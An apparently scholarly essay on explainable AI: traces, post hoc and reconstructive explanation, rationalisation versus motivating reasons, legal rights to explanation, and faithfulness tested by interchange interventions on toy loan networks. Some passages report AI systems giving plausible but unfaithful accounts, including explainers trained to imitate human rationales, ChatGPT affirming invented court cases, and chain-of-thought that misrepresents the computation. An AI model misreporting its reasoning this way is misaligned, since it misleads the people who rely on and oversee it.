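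In a sample consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints rule 37. Three facts about the organism are already established. Under the rule, if the infection also did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program displays the higher goal of identifying the organism and the rule that requires knowing its family. The physician can also use HOW to see where an established fact came from. For one of the three facts, the program displays the rule that established it. For another, it displays a note that the physician supplied the fact in answer to question 11.

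Physicians could ask about a conclusion during the consultation or after MYCIN had printed its results. The program used the same tree to answer either way, so later answers were no less accurate.

This accuracy had limits, because only the rules and their outcomes came from the record. The explanation program didn't read the code that chose which rule to try next. Its programmers had built in their own knowledge of that code, so a mistake by them would have produced a wrong explanation even if the history tree was correct.

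Users complained instead that even an accurate trace could leave them puzzled. MYCIN, for example, had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. As Southwick (1991) points out in *Explaining reasoning*, the rule existed because the drug discolours young children's teeth, but a trace could show only that the rule had fired. Traces also included rules that programmers had added for book-keeping or speed.

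A later system called XPLAIN tried to supply the missing reasons while keeping the record of the program's steps. Its designer, Swartout, used a program generator to write the expert system from a description of the subject's facts and principles. The generator recorded how it derived each step from them, so the record included the reasons for the steps as well as the steps themselves.

### Reconstructive explanation

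Wick and Thompson (1992) argued in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that traces of an expert system's reasoning suited the engineers who maintained the system better than the people who used it. They thought an effective explanation often has to reorganise that reasoning substantially and add further knowledge of the subject.

*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) separates the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which a second process builds by finding plausible connections between parts of what the system did. If the system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation may substitute a simpler one. Wick defends this by arguing that human experts do the same. They don't remember many details of how they solved a problem, so they fill the gaps from other knowledge, such as textbooks, and Wick thinks this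 freedom may be part of why their explanations are so good. It seems at least as good a reason to doubt that their explanations accurately describe how they solved the problem.

Wick also gives a reason to build separate explanations that can influence the system. People often notice a flaw in their approach while explaining it to someone else. An expert system could likewise change its strategy if a reconstruction revealed something its original reasoning had missed.

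In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk (1993) describe RIETO, a tool they built to explain production plans without using the reasoning that produced them. A production plan lists the cuts that a lathe should make, with a tool and a speed for each. RIETO takes the problem, the finished plan and a store of engineering knowledge as input. When a user asks why the plan has a certain value, RIETO finds the rules about that kind of value that apply to the job and agree with the plan, then prints the most specific one. In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting insert has size 15. RIETO prints a rule recommending that size for cuts of this type and, on request, names the textbook that the rule came from.

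RIETO can explain a plan whether it was made by the planning program, an expert or the user, so its answer can't be a report of how anyone arrived at size 15. Kühn and Birk accept this and deliberately left out the HOW command.

Kühn and Birk also ask whether such explanations deceive people. They concede that the explanations can deceive system developers, who need to know whether the planner applied its knowledge correctly. But they think end users mostly need a truthful assessment of the plan, and an explainer independent of the planner can criticise the plan. For example, if the user suggests a different value and every relevant rule favours it, RIETO reports that the user's value is better. By their standard, an explanation misleads when the solution it supports best is far from the one that works best in practice.

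A sound argument for a decision, even one that played no part in it, is a reasonable explanation for a lathe operator, who loses little by not knowing how the planner found the right insert. It is a poor explanation for an applicant who wants to dispute a refusal, because the applicant would be disputing an argument that didn't lead to the refusal.

### Lipton's division

Neural network researchers drew a similar contrast, but they had no rules to replay. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides their methods into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else we can learn from the model.

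Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that training always reaches the same solution. Network A is simulatable and decomposable, but it isn't algorithmically transparent in this sense because the same examples could have produced network B.

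Post hoc methods include text, pictures, approximations that hold near a single input, and lists of similar cases. They often leave out how the model works, but they let people keep an accurate model that nobody can follow. However, designers may end up optimising explanations to sound good. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learns to choose actions and another learns to describe the first model's strategy in words. The second model trains on explanations from human players, so it learns to produce similar ones, whether or not they match how the first model chooses.

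Lipton grants that the division isn't absolute, and it doesn't correspond to whether an explanation is late, separate or idle. A rule list whose steps are the decision can still be so long that a compact neural network is easier to follow. Conversely, some post hoc methods use values from inside the network. One finds the earlier cases whose hidden-unit values are closest to those of the new case. For example, it could compare the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 to two earlier applicants, one with 0.8 and 0.8 and the other with 0.4 and 0.3. In network B, the closest is the one with 0.8 and 0.8, whose hidden values are identical to the new applicant's. In network A, the closest is the one with 0.4 and 0.3, whom the lender refused. This explanation is late and separate, but it can distinguish two networks that no surrogate fitted to their outputs could tell apart.

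*Explaining Explanations in AI* makes the same distinction as Lipton but sets a higher standard for post hoc explanations, which are supposed to reveal how a model "behaved, and why". A method that looks only at behaviour can show how the model behaved. If "why" means what produced the output, the method would also need to describe some of the model's internal workings, which it leaves out.

### A language model as its own explainer

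Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model explaining its own answer only seems to do so without a separate explainer. The explanation comes from another run of the model. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or internal values behind the answer. If the model can't access these while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation still doesn't draw on that information.

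Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe. He thinks even "rationalisation" implies more self-reflection than the model has. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were, but this answer had no more authority than the output they were checking.

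Much depends on whether the condition in Sarkar's argument holds. The networks behind today's chatbots use intermediate values from earlier text when computing later text, so some information about how the model reached its answer may still be available when it writes the explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses that information to describe itself.

An explainer with no access at all could still give a true explanation. Suppose the lender asks a chatbot, which has seen only the scores and the decision, why the loan network approved the applicant with 0.8 and 0.3. The chatbot replies that the income score produced the whole output. This is correct if the lender runs network B and wrong if it runs network A, but the chatbot would have written the same thing in either case. So Sarkar has a good argument that self-explanations are not guaranteed to be true, but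 "cannot explain themselves" is too strong a conclusion.

He also gives other methods too much credit when he contrasts them with self-explanations. He counts LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one decision, as an explanation of the mechanism. LIME's explanations depend on how the model behaves, which isn't guaranteed for a self-explanation, but LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish network A from network B.

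### What a late explanation lacks

An engineer with the weights and the applicant's scores can rerun network A ten years after the decision and get 0.3 and 0.5 again. This explanation is exact even though it comes so late, because the rerun repeats the steps of the original computation. Neural networks can be replayed just as MYCIN could, but MYCIN's steps were rules that a doctor could read. A large network's steps are billions of multiplications and additions, so people ask for an account that someone or something writes afterwards.

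Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, doubts that anyone can give a true account of an opaque network's decision. He therefore argues that researchers should aim for understanding instead, which some philosophers think can rest on useful falsehoods, like the idealised models of science. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, similarly hold that any explanation a person can understand is only approximately correct.

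An explanation can be incomplete without being false. "One unit gave 0.3 and the other gave 0.5" omits the whole history of network A's training, but it is true. Other short explanations are false, and we can't tell which ones just from knowing that they came after the decision.

Each entry in a replayed trace is there because the program took that step, which is a reason to think the trace is accurate. The lender has no such reason to trust a letter that someone composes afterwards, and so needs other evidence. If the letter mentions savings, for example, somebody has to look inside the network to find out whether savings contributed to the 0.8.

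## Explaining a decision and justifying it

If the lender runs network B and cites an applicant's savings in the approval letter, the savings are a good reason for the loan but contributed nothing to the output. Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons, which support an action whether or not they helped bring it about, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which someone acted.

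The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may be the minister's motivating reason too. But a corrupt minister could introduce the same tax to help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks.

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that people can also have either kind of reason without the other. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief may have a motivating reason but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it can't motivate him.

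### Having a reason and acting on it

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson observed that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. In the passage quoted in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of notes on his paper, he locates the whole difficulty in the word "because". The corrupt minister knows that the tax will reduce obesity, and she may even be glad of it. An account of "because" has to explain what makes it true that she acted for her husband's company and not for the children.

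One answer is that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. But both of the minister's reasons do this for the tax, so the pattern can't show which one she acted on. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that nothing else could distinguish the reason a person acted on from the many others they had.

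Rationalization is offering a normative reason as if it had been the motivating one. (Davidson used the word more broadly, for any explanation of an action by the agent's reasons, good or bad.) The minister rationalizes when she tells reporters that she introduced the tax because of obesity. Her figures about obesity are all correct, so checking them won't expose her. Rationalizing doesn't require lying, since a press officer who believes the minister will repeat the same story sincerely.

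A network has no motives, so these terms must be adapted. The counterpart of a motivating reason is whatever in the input and the computation produced the output. Someone rationalizes the output by presenting a consideration that supports it as if that consideration had produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes reasons that explain an action but neither favour it nor motivated anyone, and the weight of −1 in network A is such a reason for its output.

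Defending a conclusion with reasons other than those that led to it is often harmless. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which a thinker arrives at a result, from the context of justification, in which the thinker defends it to others. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it a month later. People don't call the proof a rationalization, because they don't take it as an account of how the mathematician arrived at the theorem.

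A valid proof settles the matter, but a reason for granting a loan may be outweighed by others that the lender leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. A person who hears only that the joke was funny can't tell whether anybody considered the embarrassment. Similarly, knowing how the lender reached the decision would help even someone who cares only whether it was right.

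### The judge's opinion

Judges publish reasons for their decisions, and some have admitted that they came up with the reasons after deciding. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he brooded over a difficult case until he had a hunch about the just outcome, and worked out the opinion afterwards.

As Babic and colleagues describe it, an American appeals court takes the facts as the trial judge found them and asks whether the judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. It doesn't normally try to find out whether those reasons actually led to the decision. An appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too friendly to the police, but she still reviews the opinion as written. Evidence of a bribe would be different. Babic and colleagues think this approach is sensible because several lines of legal argument can lead to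 the same outcome and because judges may not know their own motives. They think people should likewise ask whether an algorithm's decision is justifiable.

A justification written after a network produces its output can be sound, just as a judge's opinion can be legally sound when it was written after a hunch. To refute the justification, a critic has to find a flaw in its argument, not just show that it was written afterward.

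But a judge who signs an opinion also commits to its rule, and lawyers in later cases will hold the court to it. The lender's letter about savings doesn't change network B, and nobody can learn from it how the network will treat the next applicant. Appeals courts also have little choice but to leave a trial judge's motives unexamined, since nobody can rerun the judge's deliberation with one fact changed, whereas the lender can rerun a network in a fraction of a second.

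In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court may uphold a government agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency relied on, whereas an appeals court may uphold a trial court's judgment for a reason the trial judge never gave. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the Commerce Department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, appeared to be contrived, though it would have been acceptable if it had been real. *Chenery* is a closer precedent than the ordinary appeal for a federal benefits office that decides claims with a neural network, because the office is an agency.

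Babic and colleagues themselves concede a further difference. An appeal reviews an existing justification, whereas a person refused by an algorithm may not have received one.

### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

Their argument for what they call justifiability has roughly these steps:

1. An effective explanation of a decision has to supply motivating reasons.
2. Post hoc methods promise motivating reasons but supply normative ones at most.
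3. An effective justification needs only normative reasons, and people can supply those by moral argument.
4. People can reasonably trust things they don't understand.
5. So people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

Step 1 makes more sense if we read it as requiring an explanation to identify whatever produced the output. Read literally, it would rule out every explanation of a network, since Babic and colleagues agree that machines generally have no discernible motivations.

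Step 2 relies on surrogate models, and it doesn't obviously apply to methods that read a network's internal values. Babic and colleagues judge surrogates more harshly than "normative at most" suggests. They imagine a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Tom can't learn from a surrogate's numbers what led the algorithm to rank him there. The numbers aren't a good normative reason either, because an automated fitting procedure doesn't reliably track moral considerations.

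Tom's justification would have to come from people. They would consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They might also insist that race and religion never count, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues would require such justifications for scarce medical resources but not for individual trades in a financial market. For many decisions in between, they suggest letting people apply for a justification.

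Their example for step 4 is paracetamol. Pharmacologists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either, as with the transparent organ rule that penalises drivers of red sports cars.

The comparison with paracetamol is weaker for a lender than for a hospital, because a drug trial also follows patients who didn't get the drug. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. The approvals were right 90% of the time, but the lender never learns how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, and they are the people most likely to demand a reason.

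Babic and colleagues also discuss a neural network, built by Stanford researchers, that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within the next three to twelve months. Explaining a prediction wouldn't settle whether doctors should tell the patient, which is a question about dignity and autonomy. But doctors may still need an explanation to decide whether to believe the forecast for a particular patient, because a network that treats asthma as a good sign can be right on average and badly wrong about someone with asthma.

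### A good reason that the lender didn't use

The step from "justifiable" to "trustworthy" becomes doubtful when a lender has a good reason for a decision but used a different one. Suppose the lender adds an input *d* to network B, with *d* equal to 1 for applicants from one district and 0 for everyone else. After training, the output is max(*a*, *b*) − 0.3*d*. People from the district defaulted more often in the lender's records, so the network forecasts repayment well. An applicant from the district with an income score of 0.7 and a savings score of 0.3 gets an output of 0.4. The lender refuses the loan and explains, "Your savings would not cover the repayments if you lost your income."

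The statement about the savings is true, and a prudent lender would care about it. But an applicant from elsewhere with the same scores gets an output of 0.7 and a loan. If the refused applicant acts on the letter by doubling the savings score to 0.6, the output is still 0.4.

If "justifiable" means only that the lender can give a good reason for each refusal, this system is reliable and justifiable, yet the applicant was wrong to trust it. Babic and colleagues go further and ask for an ethical justification of how a system distributes benefits and harms. That justification may draw on the outcomes, the process or both, and they consider it worse if it relies on a misleading story. Anyone who compared outcomes across districts would notice the gap. The lender would then have to defend the −0.3 openly or remove it, and to do either it would first have to find out what had lowered the score.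 Justifying the system therefore requires at least a partial explanation of it.

Babic and colleagues have an example of their own that supports this. An algorithm ranks 100 patients for organs, and 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, come ahead of 50 black patients in their twenties, all in good health. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that order, they write, but someone might try if a random draw had produced it. Whether the defence works then depends on whether there really was a random draw. (In this case the outcome nearly settles it, because a fair draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts.)

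A loan applicant and the lender's regulator also want to trust different things. The regulator may be satisfied that the lender's decisions are acceptable overall. The applicant needs to know whether saving more money will help them get a loan, and even an excellent justification of the whole system may not answer that.

### Neurons, purposes and reasons

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people who demand interpretable algorithms usually want something else, such as justification or protection from discrimination, and can often get it in other ways. She also denies that a causal account of a network would justify its decision. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of her paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes which neurons fired.

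She is right that the causal story isn't a justification, since the arithmetic of the loan networks contains no reason to lend anyone money. But a causal story can defeat a justification. The letter about low savings looked fine until the −0.3 was found, and arguing about savings would not have revealed it. Erasmus and colleagues object more mildly. They find it plausible that there are other solutions, but don't think this means researchers should stop trying to define interpretability.

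*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) tries to narrow the gap between neurons and reasons by calculating how strongly each neuron "speaks for" a proposition. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, one neuron speaks with strength 2.36 for the proposition that the image shows a 3. In a language model, a group of five neurons speaks most strongly for the prompt having a positive sentiment. If the method works, neurons can provide evidence for propositions that people understand, and a report of which ones fired is more useful than Krishnan's comparison suggests. The evidence would still bear only on whether the image shows a 3, not on whether anyone should act on the classification.

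One can also explain a network by its purpose. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose that organisations explain an algorithm as a product designed for certain goals, and publish a measure of how well it achieves them. A lender could do this without examining the network's inner workings. But every applicant would get the same explanation, so none of them could learn from it why their own application failed.

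Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explaining individual decisions at a higher level than mechanism. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to predict what a thing will do. For a chess computer, one could calculate the flow of electrons (the physical stance), follow the program's code (the design stance), or assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is much the easiest to use and still predicts the computer's moves quite well. Zerilli doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs and desires, only that something can play the same role in predicting what they do.

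Zerilli thinks an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it is brief and lets people predict the system's outputs, including outputs for new inputs, significantly better than chance. Describing the system in terms of beliefs and desires helps keep the explanation brief. When a town council bans tall buildings, for example, residents learn more from the two or three considerations that influenced the majority than from scans of the members' brains. Zerilli also thinks a machine that replaces human officials should, by default, meet the standard they meet, and that its explanations should be at least as predictive as theirs.

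He applies this to a network that scores prisoners for the risk of reoffending. Suppose it has learned, in effect, that a prisoner is high-risk if the seriousness of the offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale and the prisoner is over 21. Anyone who knows this can predict that an 18-year-old with an offence of seriousness 7 will count as low-risk. If the network had instead learned to associate Hispanic heritage with criminality, a prisoner who knew this could challenge the score without seeing the network's weights.

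Zerilli's prediction test shows that the lender's letter is misleading. If low savings were the reason for the refusal, an applicant from another district with the same scores would also be refused, but that applicant isn't. The test is therefore stricter than asking whether the stated reason is a good one. But predicting a decision doesn't establish what produced it, since any rule that predicts network A perfectly also predicts network B. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race. He writes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. Davidson's objection applies here, because race would fit the pattern without being the factor the model used.

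Dressel and Farid found that a rule using two variables, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as a risk tool that uses 137. Zerilli cites their study as evidence that the two variables are enough to predict the tool's output, but similar accuracy doesn't show that. Two systems that are each right 65% of the time could disagree in up to 70% of cases.

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for instance to repair a malfunction or when the short explanation predicts badly. They may also need one when a network relies on a correlation that nobody understands. If it recommends a treatment on that basis, people may know exactly what it relied on and still be unable to judge whether the recommendation is sound. Even a complete account of the weights may not help, because they lack knowledge about the world.

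### What the law requires

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific, and a lender can't just cite internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary requires the lender to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every principal reason. This applies even when the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness (the commentary's example is the age of a car). So the lender that deducted 0.3 for a district would have to disclose the district, and its letter about savings would break the rule. The changes to Regulation B that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination claims and lending programmes, not these notices.

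The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it has some freedom in choosing the principal factors. The commentary allows it to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants. For example, people who only just passed might average 0.55 for income and 0.5 for savings, while all applicants average 0.7 and 0.45. The applicant with 0.5 for income and 0.4 for savings would then fall further below the first group on savings, but further below the second on income. The lender could therefore name either factor as the main reason, although the network's calculation is the same.

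Canada considered a similar duty. According to Babic and colleagues, its Bill C-27 would have required organisations to give "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the session of Parliament ended.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but for years lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending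 her the algorithm wouldn't be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court in charge, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Like Regulation B, the judgment requires the company to disclose what it really used, not merely an acceptable reason. But neither requires a description of the network's steps. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The applicant from the penalised district could then learn that the same scores would have led to approval in another district. An applicant with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 under the original networks would learn that raising either score to 0.6 would have led to approval, whether the lender used A or B.

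Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It can't invent that role, so it must give facts about how it reached its decision. It is less clear whether those facts include what happened inside the network. If a loan officer reads the network's output and then decides, the main elements could be the officer's reasons, and the officer may not know about the −0.3.

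The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 starts to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covered the chapter that classifies and regulates these systems but not Article 86 itself, so it is debatable whether the right to an explanation has to wait for the classification. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone whose loan application is rejected automatically would probably still rely on the data protection rules and the judgment in C-203/22.

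## What makes an explanation faithful to the computation

American and European law both require a lender to report what its system actually used. Enforcing this requires a way to tell an accurate report from a merely persuasive one. Researchers call an explanation's accuracy its faithfulness, though for years they tested for it without agreeing on a definition.

### Faithful or merely convincing

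Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A printout of every weight is faithful but convinces nobody, while a program that learns to imitate human explanations, like the one Lipton describes, can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's reasoning.

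"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who knew how the model had reached its prediction wouldn't need the explanation. It also argues against comparing explanations with the reasons for the correct answer, because wrong predictions need explaining too, and the comparison favors accounts of what the model should have done over accounts of what it did.

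An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when the prediction is wrong. Users will trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

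### Outputs, inputs and steps

Defining a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process" does not specify how much of the process it must get right. The least demanding standard, often called fidelity, requires only that the explanation agree with the network's outputs. Surrogates such as LIME are designed to meet only this standard.

A stricter standard requires the explanation to name the inputs on which the output depends. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this standard to language models by identifying the concepts in a question that most affect the model's answer and checking whether the model's explanation mentions them. The strictest of the three standards also requires the explanation to describe the steps between input and output correctly.

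Suppose someone explains the loan decisions by saying that the network starts with the savings score and adds any surplus of income over savings. This explanation gives network B's correct output for every applicant, and it correctly predicts how changing an input affects the output. For the applicant with an income score of 0.8 and a savings score of 0.3, it correctly implies that raising savings by 0.1 would shrink the surplus by 0.1 and leave the output at 0.8. But network B never computes that surplus, and testing more applicants wouldn't expose the error.

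Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers testing faithfulness often assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They named this the model assumption and left its merits for later discussion. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions, even when the models compute those predictions differently and correct explanations would have to differ. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds a difficulty for language models, which can give different outputs on different runs even when the model and the input are the same.

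### Swapping values inside the network

To test an account of a network's steps, a researcher has to change something between the input and the output. In the theory of causal abstraction, an account is an abstraction of a network if its quantities can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a part always has the effect the account predicts for changing the matching quantity.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace an internal value with its value from another input, and let the calculation finish. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, hypothetically by adding the first two and then adding the third to their sum. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. If some group of units holds the sum of the first two numbers, then giving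 those units the values they have for (4, 5, 6) should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

In network A, one unit holds the surplus of income over savings. Its value is 0.5 for the applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.3, and 0.1 for an applicant with income 0.4 and savings 0.3. Replacing the first applicant's 0.5 with 0.1 lowers the output to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, a refusal, as "savings plus the surplus of income" predicts. The corresponding unit in network B holds the surplus of savings over income, which is 0 for both applicants, so swapping its values leaves the output at 0.8.

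Someone might reply that network B keeps the surplus of income in its other unit, the one that holds the income score. Swapping that unit's 0.8 for 0.4 does give an output of 0.4, but this is a coincidence, as a value from another applicant makes clear:

| Applicant who supplies the value | Prediction | Network A, surplus unit | Network B, surplus unit | Network B, income unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
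| *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Whenever income is at least as high as savings, network B's hidden layer holds the income score and a zero, so no method of reading the layer could recover the surplus.

Swaps also show whether a network uses the information it contains. Geiger and colleagues built a small adding network in which one unit holds the exact sum of the first two inputs but has an output weight of zero. The result comes entirely from another unit, which adds all three inputs at once. A researcher who only looked for the sum of the first two inputs would find it in the first unit, but swapping that unit's value would not change the network's output.

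Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the account and the network give the same output, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it directly as a measure of faithfulness. The three applicants from the first table of loan decisions (0.8 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4) allow nine swaps, because each applicant's calculation can take its new surplus from any of the three, including the same applicant. The account "savings plus the surplus of income" predicts all nine outputs of network A. If we swap network B's own surplus unit, the account predicts only the three outputs where applicants supply their own value and nothing changes. Without those three swaps, it scores six out of six for network A and none out of six for network B.

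A perfect score over all possible swaps shows that the account describes the network correctly at its own level of detail, but other accounts might also pass.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Researchers can therefore always find a counterexample to show that a method is unfaithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

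They suggest two ways of grading faithfulness. A method may be faithful for some models and tasks but not others, or only for some inputs. For example, "the network outputs the income score" describes network B exactly for applicants whose income is at least as high as their savings, so those applicants could rely on it, but it is wrong for everyone else.

Leaving something out makes an explanation wrong only if the network uses it, so the argument that every explanation must deviate somewhere is too hasty. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe a handmade network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Their explanation of the network has only three steps: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second does, and compare the answers. It omits nearly all the numbers in the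 network, yet they confirmed with software that it predicts the result of every permitted swap.

An example in the same paper shows how easily an account can discard too much. The network computes the larger of two numbers as (ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) + *a* + *b*)/2. Geiger and colleagues merge the first two units into a single yes-or-no variable, whether *a* is at least *b*, and present the result as an abstraction of the network, in which it checks which number is larger and outputs that one. But the network also uses the size of the gap between the numbers. When *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3, the two units hold 0.5 and 0. If we replace these with 0.1 and 0, the values they hold when *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3, the merged variable is still "yes", so the output should still be 0.8. The network instead outputs (0.1 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

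Explanations of trained networks usually match the computation only in part. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 88% of a hard set of test sentences, compared with 46% for a simpler network. They suspected that BERT worked out how matching phrases in the two sentences were related and then combined the results. To test this for a given pair of phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, they took 1,000 examples and tried swaps between all million ordered pairs of them. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer.

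For almost every kind of phrase, they found a substantial set for BERT and a much smaller one for the simpler network. That is good evidence that BERT does something like what they suspected. But they found each set by running the swaps, so no one can use the result to predict whether the account will hold for a new sentence.

A grade also depends on choices, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list three: how to compare the explanation's result with the network's, which changes to try and how often, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They think the choices should depend on the use, since safety may require an explanation to be perfect for some inputs but only roughly right for others. A single figure such as "90% faithful" therefore means little to an applicant who doesn't know whether the other 10% includes people like them.

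### Four conditions

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation. They have in mind the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, and they break the definition down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference to the conclusion. If someone could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
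- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasons, and not on something else such as an ulterior motive.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses every critical cause, though not every calculation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

The lender that subtracts 0.3 for applicants from one district shows why relevance isn't enough. If its letter to the refused applicant had given the income score of 0.7 as the reason instead of the savings, it would have named a relevant factor, since a score of 0.9 would have raised the output from 0.4 to 0.6 and led to approval. But the letter would still have been badly incomplete, because it left out the district.

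A post hoc explanation is written after the decision. If faithfulness required the text to influence the decision, every such explanation would fail, however accurate. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by distinguishing two properties. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. It has causal faithfulness if the prediction also depends on the text, which is possible only if the model writes the text first. For a post hoc explanation to be faithful, the decision therefore has to depend on the factors that the text names rather than on the text.

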